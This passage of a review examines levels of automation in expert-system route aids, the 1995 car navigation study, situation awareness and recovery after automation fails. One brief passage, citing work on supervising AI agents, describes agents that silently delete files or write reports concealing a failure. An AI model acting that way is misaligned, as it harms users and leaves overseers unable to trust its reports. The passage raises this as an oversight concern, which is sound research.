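# Graded expert-system advice in navigation tasks and its effect on operator awareness

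## What does it mean to automate a route decision by degrees?

A level of automation describes how a person and a computer divide the work of making a decision and carrying it out. The levels range from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything, with no way for the person to intervene. In between, the computer may advise, ask permission, or go ahead unless the person objects. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have compared these arrangements since the 1980s, mostly with pilots in mind. But the central study of route decisions, published by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris in 1995, used a car navigation task. They reported that people understood the situation better, and recovered better when the computer failed, if they had still been making the decisions themselves.

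If that finding holds generally, designers have a reason to stop short of full automation even when the computer picks better routes than the person would. Whether it holds depends partly on what researchers mean by "advice" and "failure", and they have not always meant the same things.

### Expert systems and the crowded cockpit

The computer aid in these early studies was an expert system, a program that applies stored rules or specialist knowledge to recommend or make decisions. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, surveyed the field for a US Air Force laboratory. One of his main examples was MYCIN, which diagnosed infectious diseases and suggested treatment. MYCIN stored medical knowledge as if-then rules and worked backwards from the goal of finding the cause of the infection. It used patient data to pick out plausible causes, asked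 the doctor questions to support or rule out each one, and ranked those that remained. The doctor could ask why a question had come up, and the program would display the rule behind it. Martin thought pilots were unlikely to accept an expert system that could not show its reasoning in this way.

Some of these programs proved useful. Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, to configure every order for its VAX computers, and in one three-month period more than 85 percent of over 3,000 configurations had no errors. But most expert systems were still prototypes. Martin tabulated 179 from a 1985 catalog, and nine of them were on sale.

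Cockpit designers wanted the technology because pilots had too much to do. In an older fighter such as the F-4, each switch and dial had one purpose. In *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, written in the late 1980s, McDaniel explained that newer cockpits looked tidier but were harder to operate, because pilots had to step through menus to reach a function and had less time to do it in a faster aircraft. Martin listed navigation and mission planning among the likeliest first uses, including replanning after unexpected events in flight. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was already funding a program of this kind, the Pilot's Associate, which Rouse and Hummel (1987) described in *The Pilot's Associate* as a network of cooperating expert systems. Its stated purpose was to improve the pilot's awareness of the situation.

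McDaniel was concerned that designers were recasting the pilot as a manager who watches over automated systems, because people are unreliable at watching. He cited an L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a defective warning light bulb. An expert system that relieves an overloaded pilot could also leave that pilot with a monitoring job that people do badly.

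### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Endsley, who had led research on expert systems and fighter cockpits at the aircraft maker Northrop, turned this worry into something researchers could measure. She defined situation awareness as perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). Her slides for a London audience, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, place situation awareness before decision making, and decision making before performance. At level 1, a driver sees that the fuel gauge is low and that a sign warns of a bridge closure. At level 2, the driver understands that a detour would use most of the remaining fuel. At level 3, the driver realizes that the last junction before the bridge is two minutes away and that there will be no easy way back after it.

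Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, to measure situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator about the current situation. Kaber's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* describes a version for airline pilots with about 45 questions: 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection. The software stores the answers, and the flight resumes where it stopped. Researchers later compare the answers with the recorded state of the simulated aircraft. SAGAT has the advantage of not relying on people's opinions of their own awareness, but it tests what they can report with the displays hidden. A pilot who knows where to find the altitude but doesn't remember it gets that question wrong.

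The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty people have in taking over a task that automation has been doing. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley wrote that people removed from control are often slower to respond when something goes wrong, may not know which correction is needed, and may have lost some of their manual skills. One of their examples was a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine failed gradually. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realize how serious the problem had become until the autopilot failed. The aircraft stalled and came within seconds of hitting the ocean.

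Comparing automation levels therefore requires two measures. Routine performance is how well the person and the automation do the task together while the automation works. Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and how well the person does the task after the automation fails or is removed. An arrangement can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as with the 747, which had been flying acceptably until shortly before it fell.

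### Five levels, from no help to no say

In 1987 Endsley proposed a scheme for expert systems in the cockpit, and she and Kiris used it in their 1995 experiment. The scheme defines five levels of automation by assigning five roles (suggesting, concurring, vetoing, deciding and acting) to the person or the computer. The assignments below come from Gawron (2019), *Automation in Aviation*. Two of the levels had names in the 1995 study that now sound odd, so plainer names are given first.

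| Level | Name in the 1995 study | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | None | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Automation by consent | Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Concurs |
| Automation subject to veto | Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

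In a hypothetical example, a driver can take any of three roads to a town across a river. The car's expert system scores each road in minutes, and the lowest score is best. The score is the sum of the driving time, the chance of a closure multiplied by the 40-minute delay a closure would cause, and two minutes for every liter of fuel.

| Route | Driving time | Fuel | Chance of closure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
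| Motorway | 50 minutes | 5 liters | 5% | 50 + 2 + 10 = 62 |
| Bridge | 40 minutes | 4 liters | 25% | 40 + 10 + 8 = 58 |
| Back road | 56 minutes | 3 liters | 10% | 56 + 4 + 6 = 66 |

Under manual control the driver sees no scores. They have to look up the times, fuel use and closure reports, weigh them, choose a road and drive it. They may well weigh these factors worse than the formula does, for example by ignoring fuel. But by the end they know that the bridge is the fast but risky option.

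With decision support, the screen recommends the bridge, but the driver still has to choose a road and steer. The driver should look at the recommendation and, if they are careful, the figures behind it. They may also accept the advice every time without checking the figures. The level of automation determines what the driver has to do, but it cannot guarantee that they think about the choice.

Under automation by consent, the car proposes the bridge and waits. The driver now checks one proposal and decides whether to agree, instead of comparing three roads. The car takes the bridge if the driver presses "yes" and stays where it is if they do nothing. McDaniel's list of levels includes a very similar one, in which the system pauses indefinitely until the pilot gives a "go".

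When automation is subject to veto, the driver's silence counts as approval rather than refusal. The car announces that it will take the bridge and, say, ten seconds later sets off unless the driver objects. To stop it, the driver has to be looking at the right moment, spot a reason to object, and press "stop" in time. A distracted driver behaves the same way as one who has considered the bridge and approves of it.

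With full automation, the car takes the bridge. The driver doesn't need to look at anything or make a decision, and has no control that would change the route.

In the step from decision support to automation by consent, the computer takes over both the choice of route and the driving. If people recover worse after automation by consent than after decision support, a researcher cannot tell from the five-level scheme alone which of the two changes caused the difference.

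### Ten levels, built from four functions

A later scheme pulls these apart. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, objected to the habit of giving each task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine. They divided the work into four functions, which apply to the river crossing without much strain:

- monitoring, or taking in the state of things (reading the map, the closure reports and the fuel gauge);
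- generating, or drawing up options (finding that there are three roads);
- selecting, or deciding on one (settling on the bridge);
- implementing, or carrying it out (driving there).

The person, the computer or both together can perform each function. Endsley and Kaber picked ten of the possible combinations, which Kaber and Endsley's earlier paper lists in full:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
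|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
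| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The person's share of the decision does not shrink steadily as the level number rises. At level 6 the person and the computer share the choice, while at level 7 the person chooses alone, but only from options the computer has produced. A driver at level 7 could choose freely between the motorway and the bridge without learning that the back road exists.

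The scheme also covers more than machines could do at the time. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a report to NASA by Mississippi State University and SA Technologies on work done in 1999, matched the ten levels to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner. The aircraft's real modes were mostly at the lower levels and often helped only with implementing. For the higher levels, the team had to imagine an expert system in the flight management computer that would draw up flight plans, check the safety and efficiency of both its own plans and the pilot's, and choose the best one.

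"Decision support" means different things in the two schemes. In the 1987 scheme, the computer suggests options, and the person chooses one and carries it out. In the ten-level scheme, the person still decides, but the computer carries out the choice. Kaber's example is an MD-11 pilot who programs a flight plan into the cockpit computer. Our driver would pick the bridge under either meaning, but under the second the car would do the driving. None of the ten levels matches decision support as Endsley and Kiris used it, because the human alone implements the choice only under manual control, where the computer offers no options. Results for "decision support" in a ten-level experiment, good or poor, are therefore only weak evidence for or against the 1995 finding. Martin's 1986 survey used "decision support system" in a third sense, for business software that helps a manager query data and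 models, as distinct from an expert system that reasons from rules. From here on, the term has its 1987 meaning unless otherwise noted.

To compare experiments across schemes, researchers often use a broader scale, the degree of automation. It builds on a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, also summarized by Gawron, that divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. The degree of automation rises when the computer takes over later stages or does more within a stage. A device that only displays closure reports has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the device also works out the expected delay, higher still if it recommends a road, and near the top for a car that drives itself across the bridge. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, used the scale to state a general worry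 about automation, that it helps while it is correct but does more harm when it fails if it has been doing more.

### Three ways for the aid to fail

"Fails" covers at least three different events, and they make different demands on the driver.

The aid may stop working. If the screen goes dark a mile before the junction, the driver knows at once that they must choose a road without it. How well they choose depends on how much they already know about the three roads and how quickly they can find out the rest. This is the easiest kind of failure to stage in a laboratory, and Kaber and Endsley did so by switching people to manual control for a minute at a time. McDaniel wanted designers to soften such failures. Under one of his sixteen rules, an automated function that fails should cue the pilot to take control and hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot does.

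The aid may instead keep working and give wrong advice. Suppose heavy rain has raised the chance of a bridge closure from 25 to 50 percent, but the expert system still uses the old figure. The bridge's true score is now 68, the worst of the three, yet the screen recommends it exactly as before. The driver does not have to take over here but does need a habit of checking the advice. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without weighing other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favor a system's output even when other information contradicts it. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's recommended maneuver in about 57 percent of the trials in which it was the worse one. They followed correct advice about 75 percent of the time, so they were catching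 some of the errors.

The aid may also fail without alerting the driver. If the chime that normally signals a road closure ahead is broken, the driver hears nothing and concludes that the bridge is open. Something similar happened at Detroit in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off with its flaps and slats wrongly set. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on an automated warning that should have caught the mistake but did not work, and nobody checked by hand. One person on board survived. In a case like this, the driver or pilot has to notice that a signal is missing before they can begin to recover.

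These three kinds do not cover everything that goes wrong between people and automation. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer, expecting it to take them to a navigation beacon named Rozo. In the computer's database "R" stood for Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, so the computer followed the entry and turned the aircraft away from Cali. According to Endsley's slides, the crew took more than a minute to notice and then several minutes to work out what had happened. They steered back towards their course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close the terrain was, and crashed.

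Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions that are too narrow or too broad weaken any theory of how people respond to failures, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on the display, arguing that the crew needs to be able to see what the automation is doing, whether it has broken down or is performing as designed. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues prefer to sort cases by how the person and the automation interact. An experiment in which a route aid's screen goes blank therefore tests only one kind of trouble, since a driver who copes well with a blank screen may still follow a confident recommendation onto a closed bridge.

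## What did the 1995 car navigation experiment find?

Endsley and Kiris tested five levels of help from an expert system in a simulated car navigation task, from manual control to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and people had to make the decisions alone. The researchers looked at how well people understood the situation and how long they took to decide after the failure.

This description is second-hand, drawn mainly from the summary in *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (Kaber, Onal and Endsley, 2000), a paper about remotely controlled robots. Endsley also worked on the original paper, so the summary is well informed but not an independent check on the results. It indicates which conditions did better, but not by how many seconds or correct answers.

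### Understanding, recovery and the order of the levels

The experiment produced three results, and summaries that run them together tend to claim too much.

First, according to Kaber and colleagues, people understood the situation (level 2 of situation awareness) less well under full automation than under manual control. The same was true in the semi-autonomous conditions, where the person and the expert system shared the work. In the river example, a driver who has just agreed to the bridge may know that the car is heading there, but may not have worked out that a closure would leave them short of fuel for the detour, because nothing they had to do required it.

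The second result was that people had more trouble recovering after full automation than after the intermediate levels. The experiment measured recovery by decision time, which shows how quickly people decided but not how well they chose. A driver who picks a road five seconds after the screen goes dark counts as recovering faster than one who spends half a minute comparing all three, even if the faster driver picks a worse road.

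The third result is the ordering of the levels, which has less evidence behind it than the five-step scheme suggests. Full automation led to worse recovery than the intermediate levels, and manual control led to better understanding than the automated conditions. But Kaber and colleagues treat the intermediate levels as a group, so their account doesn't establish that decision support beats automation by consent, or that consent beats a veto. It therefore gives a carmaker little help in choosing between a system that acts only if the driver approves and one that acts unless the driver stops it.

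The old names for the levels make comparison even harder because similar names can describe different amounts of human control. In the 1995 study, "monitored AI" let the person veto the computer. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report on air traffic control, describes McDaniel's "monitored automation" as a level where the operator can watch but cannot override.

The results for understanding and recovery also don't match exactly. People at the intermediate levels lost some understanding, yet they recovered with less trouble than people coming from full automation. Perhaps they had lost less understanding, or perhaps they had stayed in practice at some part of the decision, which would help them even if they understood the situation poorly. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness mainly to people processing information more passively when the computer decides,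 but slower recovery could have more than one cause.

### Did intermediate help "preserve" awareness?

A popular summary of the study is that intermediate support preserved situation awareness. Whether that is fair depends on what intermediate support is compared with. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern that Kaber and colleagues describe.

| Condition | Questions about the situation answered correctly, out of 20 | Time to decide without the expert system |
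|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 16 | 10 seconds |
| Intermediate levels | 13 | 14 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 | 22 seconds |

Compared with people who worked without help, those with full automation answered six fewer questions correctly, and those with intermediate levels of help answered three fewer. Intermediate help therefore halved the loss of awareness but did not eliminate it. The intermediate group also took four seconds longer than the manual group, while the full-automation group took twelve seconds longer.

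The study supports the claim that the intermediate levels led to a smaller loss of awareness than full automation. The evidence is clearest for recovery, where the reported difference between the intermediate levels and full automation is explicit. "Preserved" would be inaccurate because Kaber and colleagues report that the intermediate group did not understand the situation as well as the manual group.

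Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, a Chinese-language review of research on airliner cockpits, goes further and writes that the 1995 study proved that a moderate level of automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. One laboratory experiment cannot prove this for cockpits, and "make up for" suggests that pilots regain all the awareness they lost. Xu also cites the 1995 paper, among other sources, for the statement that cockpit automation contributed, directly or indirectly, to several major crashes. That statement has to rest on accident investigations, whereas the 1995 paper reports an experiment in which participants navigated a simulated car.

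In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) more cautiously count the study among those that give some evidence that a medium degree of automation helps people maintain awareness and skills. They call the evidence as a whole "somewhat mixed".

If a consent button only reduces the loss of awareness rather than preventing it, adding one doesn't fully solve the takeover problem. The designer still has to plan for a driver who takes over knowing less than they would have known without any help, perhaps by adding an earlier warning or a display that shows why the system chose the bridge.

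### What one simulated task can and cannot show

The effect of automation is hard to isolate from accident reports. The 747 crew over the Pacific differed from other crews in many ways besides the autopilot, so nobody can say how they would have done with less automation. In a simulator, researchers can change the level of automation while keeping the task the same, and the expert system can fail without anyone getting hurt. The 1995 study is therefore reasonable evidence that the level of automation itself affects how people cope when help suddenly disappears.

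The experiment is much weaker evidence about other tasks. In 1997 the National Research Council noted that researchers were assuming that general principles of automation hold across different kinds of work. But most of what they had learned came from cockpits and, to a lesser extent, from manufacturing and process control, and the Council warned that some of the effects might not carry over to air traffic controllers. The car navigation experiment added only one new setting, and a fairly forgiving one, because a driver who needs more time to choose a road can usually pull over, while a pilot cannot.

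The study also doesn't settle what would happen with experts. Experience could push the result either way. A taxi driver who has crossed the river every day for ten years already knows about the back road, so they would lose little without the expert system. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and report that expert users also rely on AI too much, especially when the work lies slightly outside their specialty. Their example is an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

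People using an aid can lose track of a situation within minutes, but they lose skills over months or years. An experiment on a single simulated task can detect the first kind of loss but provides little evidence about the second. People's experiences with an aid also matter, not just how long they have used it. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that automation failures affected people's behavior more strongly than a run of reliable performance did. Earlier studies from the same group had found that people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. The first failure may therefore come when people are least prepared, and how they respond to it need not predict how they would handle the fifth.

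### When the aid is wrong instead of gone

The most important limit of the 1995 experiment is that people did not have to work out whether a confident recommendation was mistaken. Instead, the expert system failed and they had to manage without it.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows why this matters, because it tested both kinds of trouble. They asked 56 engineering students, none of whom had done the task before, to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Valves leaked or jammed and sensors broke, and the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Some worked without help. The others had one of three aids:

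- the first diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student;
- the second also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out;
- the third did everything itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

The second aid is close to decision support in the 1995 sense, and the third is close to automation by consent. Students had trouble returning to manual work only with the third aid. This fits the 1995 finding that people recover better when the computer has been doing less, and it shows that the trouble can begin even when the person still has to approve the computer's actions. But students accepted the aid's output uncritically regardless of how much the aid did, so leaving the actions to them gave no clear protection when the aid was wrong.

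In the group's earlier studies, which used the same kind of task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not properly checked it against the other available information. Only a minority of the people who had checked everything they needed to made the error. In the river example, the equivalent check would be to look up the current closure report before accepting the suggested bridge, which takes some effort when the screen's advice has been right all week.

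Other experiments suggest that the level of automation does affect how much harm wrong advice causes. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming in flight. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that made recommendations. The pilots often followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, so their training was not enough to protect them. Rovira and colleagues found much the same in 2007 with command and control decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific option as the best.

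Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found a result that runs against the 1995 ordering. They compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator objected. After the automation failed completely, people who had worked with the second, more automated aid did better. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because the veto gave them a fixed interval for it. Manzey and colleagues caution that the result is hard to interpret, because the two groups worked under different time pressure and practice had strong effects. Still, it suggests that how people use their time at a given level of automation can matter more than the level itself. For example, a driver who has ten seconds to stop the car from taking the bridge might read the closure report, while a driver with no time limit might just tap the recommended road.

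### How researchers cite the study now

Researchers still cite the study three decades later, and many of them now work on AI. Most of the recent papers cite it for the general danger of being out of the loop, and few mention its results at the intermediate levels.

Some researchers cite the 1995 paper for its concepts rather than its findings. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to companies and regulators who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance without explaining what the human does. They use the 1995 paper to separate two meanings of the phrase. A person can be in the control loop, able to change what happens, or in the information loop, understanding what is going on. Wilson and colleagues think Endsley and Kiris mainly meant the second. The distinction is useful because a driver with a stop button is in the control loop even while asleep.

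*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, cites the 1995 paper among others for the point that higher levels of automation can leave users less able to understand a system or step in. That wording is fair to the 1995 paper, since it refers to higher levels and says "can". It omits the loss of understanding at intermediate levels, which would have been relevant because the 2026 study is about users who keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to what they approve.

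*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites the experiment for a broader claim that people in monitoring roles notice failures later, process information more passively and need time to work out the state of the system before they can step in. The need for time fits the 1995 result on decision time well. Testing whether people notice failures later requires a separate experiment where the failure is hard to spot. The paper cites other studies for its claim that awareness and recovery get worse as the degree of automation rises.

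Mitchell and colleagues go furthest in applying the 1995 study to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires, and they cite the study for several parts of this argument, including the out-of-the-loop problem, complacency and the knowledge people need to take over when automation fails. They don't mention the car navigation task or the smaller loss of awareness at intermediate levels of automation.

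Agents often ask for permission before they act, which is a form of automation by consent. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They omit the 1995 finding that understanding also fell in the semi-autonomous conditions, which would have supported their view that asking for approval is not enough. The recovery result, however, suggests that some involvement is better than none.

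Other parts of their argument need different evidence. They worry that skills fade with extended use, which a single simulated task cannot measure, though they cite newer research on this. They also worry about agents that silently delete files or write reports that conceal a failure, because users would not see a blank screen alerting them to the problem. One remedy they propose is for users to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. None of the five levels in the 1995 study worked that way. Under decision support, the computer made its suggestion before the person decided.

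## Why might making the decision oneself help recovery?

After an expert system fails, a person has to notice the failure, work out the situation, choose what to do and then do it. Someone who recovers slowly could be losing time at any of these steps, and the decision times from the 1995 experiment don't show which one. This matters for design because an alarm helps a driver who hasn't noticed that the screen is blank, but not one who has noticed and no longer remembers how to plan a route.

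Researchers have proposed five main causes of operators being out of the loop: lapses of vigilance, complacency, passive processing of information, changed feedback and loss of skill. Definitions of the term often combine several of these. One international working group defined drivers as out of the loop when they are unaware of the traffic because they are "not actively monitoring, making decisions or providing input to the driving task". Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, criticize this definition for not explaining its key terms. Their own group of human factors specialists initially disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was.

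### Five ways to recover slowly

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for something that rarely happens. Kaber and Endsley point out that automation can make this harder, because a person who only monitors has less to do by hand but often has more indicators to check. Suppose a driver has watched the car choose roads for an hour. Their mind wanders, the screen goes blank, and eight seconds pass before they notice. This delay comes before the driver does anything, and it should grow with time spent watching. An alarm should remove much of it, though the driver may still have missed a closure report while daydreaming.

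A complacent driver also misses closure reports, but may be wide awake. They have stopped checking because the aid has been right all week, and they talk to a passenger instead. Complacency should therefore depend on the aid's record, not on the length of the watch. An experimenter could test this by keeping the watch the same length for everyone and varying how often the aid makes mistakes. If people who have seen it make mistakes check the reports more often and recover faster, complacency is the more likely cause.

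Passive processing is different because the information does reach the driver. Kaber and Endsley describe a passive information processor as someone who observes what the computer does and agrees or disagrees with it. The driver reads that the bridge has a 25 percent chance of closure and that the tank is low, but never puts the two facts together because the car has already chosen the bridge. When the screen goes blank, the driver has to start the comparison that a driver under manual control finished several minutes earlier.

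SAGAT questions could reveal this pattern. Researchers might ask drivers what chance of closure the screen showed for the bridge (level 1) and whether the remaining fuel would cover a detour (level 2). If drivers with automation do as well as manual drivers on level 1 and worse on level 2, they took in the facts but didn't work out what the facts meant. Lapses of vigilance and complacency should lower the level 1 score too, since both keep drivers from taking in the facts. A driver who has only lost skill could do well at both levels and still be slow to choose.

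The pattern isn't conclusive, however. If the level 1 questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, they can't detect a loss. Complacency can also cause passive processing, as when a driver glances at the closure figure but doesn't think about it because the aid is usually right.

The loss of awareness in the 1995 experiment was a loss of understanding, which is why Endsley and Kiris favored passive processing as the explanation. Carmody and Gluckman had reported a similar loss in 1993, in a simulation where people handled several tasks at once. Their paper, *Task specific effects of automation and automation failure on performance, workload and situational awareness*, makes it less likely that the 1995 result was specific to the car navigation task. But as the title indicates, the effects depended on which task the computer took over, so a designer can't assume that automating different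 tasks will reduce understanding equally.

The fourth possible explanation is changed feedback. Merat and colleagues cite experiments by Wickens and Kessel from around 1980, in which people outside the manual control loop were slower to detect a change in how the system responded to its controls, and recovered less well, than people who had stayed in the loop. This may be because someone steering feels such a change through their hands, while someone watching has to see it. If so, giving the watcher the missing signal, for example by making the wheel move as the car steers itself, should shrink the difference even though the computer is still steering.

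This explanation works better for steering than for choosing a route. Merat and colleagues divide driving into three nested tasks. Drivers adjust the wheel and pedals within milliseconds or seconds, plan maneuvers such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and choose routes over minutes or hours. Drivers can learn a lot about the first task from the feel of the wheel, but almost nothing about which road is less likely to close. For route choice, the more relevant feedback is how the driver's own choices turned out, which drivers don't get if they made no choice.

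Finally, people may lose the skill of choosing a route. The driver notices the blank screen immediately and understands the fuel problem, but is slow or clumsy at comparing three routes after a year without doing it. Awareness scores would be normal, but recovery would be poor even if someone gave the driver a full summary of the situation. Practice should restore the skill. Even an hour-long experiment can produce a similar difference in beginners. The manual group practises choosing routes for an hour and the automation group doesn't, so the manual group may be faster afterwards just because it has learned more.

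Several of these causes can operate at once, and few experiments have tried to separate them. Merat and colleagues describe the belief that more automation makes drivers worse at stepping in as "commonly suggested, but currently without concrete evidence". Their assessment is too strong for automation in general, given the laboratory results already described. It is fairer for driving research, where researchers have used the same label for drivers with their hands off the wheel and drivers who are daydreaming.

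### Backseat drivers

To find out whether people are harmed more by not choosing the route or by not driving, researchers need to compare people who only choose the route with people who only steer. Psychologists who study how people learn the layout of a new place have created both groups.

Bakdash, Linkenauger and Proffitt (2008), in *Comparing decision-making and control for learning a virtual environment*, had people explore a virtual city. Some chose where to go and also operated the controls, some only chose, and some only operated the controls. People who only chose learned the city about as well as people who did both, while those who only operated the controls learned much less. By this account, a driver who chooses which bridge to take and lets the car drive should keep most of their knowledge of the roads.

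Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren ran two experiments at Brown University using a virtual hedge maze containing eight hidden objects, including a sink and a well. Each experiment tested a different kind of knowledge, and making the decisions oneself helped with only one kind.

*Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation: Acquisition of Graph Knowledge* (Chrastil and Warren, 2015) reports an experiment in which people learned a maze either by walking through it in a headset or by watching a video. Half of each group chose their own way and the other half followed a set path. Everyone then had to walk through the corridors from one object to another, often with a barrier that forced a detour. This tested graph knowledge, or knowing which places connect to which. Among the people who had walked, those who had chosen their own way were better at finding routes. Walking by itself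 made no significant difference.

In the earlier experiment, described in a companion paper, Chrastil and Warren (2013) tested people's "survey knowledge", which means knowing distances and directions as if from a map. They compared six groups, totalling 112 people, who spent ten minutes in the maze on foot, in a wheelchair or watching a video, either choosing their route or following someone else's. During the test, the maze disappeared and people had to walk straight to where they thought an object had been.

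Choosing the route made no difference to this task. Averaged over the eight shortcuts in the test, people who had walked and chosen their own way set off about 71 degrees wrong, and people an experimenter had led by the arm set off about 68 degrees wrong. Random guessing would give 90 degrees. Walking did help, as the two walking groups together were off by about 70 degrees, compared with about 81 for the two video groups.

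Chrastil and Warren conclude that making decisions teaches people how places connect, while moving their own bodies teaches them distances and directions. The connections are more useful to a driver who finds a bridge closed, because the driver needs to know that the back road branches off before the river but can manage without the town's compass bearing.

They suggest that deciding might help through attention and prediction. A person who has to choose a turn looks for whatever distinguishes the options. A driver who chooses to turn left also expects the bridge to come into view and corrects their mental picture if it doesn't, whereas a driver whose car makes the turn for them has no prediction to correct. Both ideas are close to the passive-processing account, and the prediction idea describes how active processing could leave someone better prepared.

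But people who choose their own route can also see less of the environment. In the 2013 experiment, the guided groups drew better maps of the maze from memory overall. The worst maps came from people who had steered through the video with a keyboard, and they had visited the eight objects less evenly than people who explored on foot. The guided groups saw a path that a walker had taken, which covered the maze better. Similarly, a driver who always picks the motorway never learns about the back road that a good expert system might have taken them down.

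Other studies are less consistent. Chrastil and Warren review several that used ordinary computer screens. Two of these had found opposite results, and the researchers then ran a joint experiment, in which people who had passively watched someone else explore were more accurate than the explorers. Chrastil and Warren judged any effect in these early studies to be small and easily upset by minor changes in procedure. In their own 2015 experiment, deciding helped people who walked, but Bakdash and colleagues found a benefit even in people who weren't operating the controls, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

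None of these experiments included an expert system that gave advice or broke down. The guided participants had no proposal to approve, so their condition was closer to full automation than to automation by consent. The tests also measured what people remembered about a place, while the 1995 experiment measured how fast participants made the next decision. The spatial experiments make it plausible that people learn less when they give up a decision, even when they see the same things along the way. They don't show how much people still learn if a computer suggests an answer first.

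### Feeling in control

Another explanation involves the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) note in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* that some researchers regard loss of this sense as one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem.

In a flight simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, people had to steer an aircraft away from a collision. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At each higher level, the computer took over one more step, first choosing the heading, then also entering it, and finally also carrying it out. People reported feeling less responsible for the maneuver as the computer did more.

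Ueda and colleagues' own experiments gave a different result. Thirty people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the center of a moving bar, while the computer secretly removed some of their error. After each trial they rated how much the cursor had felt under their control. The ratings were higher when the computer removed 33 percent of the error than when it didn't help. At 66 percent they were no longer clearly higher, and under full automation they fell below the unaided level. A second experiment, with another thirty people, tested levels from 80 to 95 percent and found that the feeling of control began to decline above 90 percent.

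The two studies differ in what people gave up. Ueda and colleagues' participants moved the joystick throughout and saw the cursor do roughly what they wanted, only better. In the flight simulator, the computer took over whole steps, beginning with the decision. The 1995 navigation task is more like the flight simulator, so automating the choice of route probably weakens drivers' sense of agency as well.

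A weaker sense of agency could slow recovery in two ways. It might make people think less about the situation, which would help explain passive processing. Or it might make them hesitate to take over even when they understand the situation, which would be an alternative explanation to awareness. Researchers could distinguish between these by comparing people with equal SAGAT scores. If those who felt less in control still recovered more slowly, awareness couldn't be the whole explanation.

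Ueda and colleagues didn't have the automation fail, so their results can't settle whether making the decision oneself helps recovery. They suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to maintain their sense of agency. That is sensible for a joystick task but risky for route planning, because a driver who makes small steering corrections may feel in control of the journey while knowing nothing about the other two roads.

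### Is awareness a good predictor of performance?

The awareness account also depends on whether researchers can measure awareness, and whether a higher score goes with better performance. Both have been controversial.

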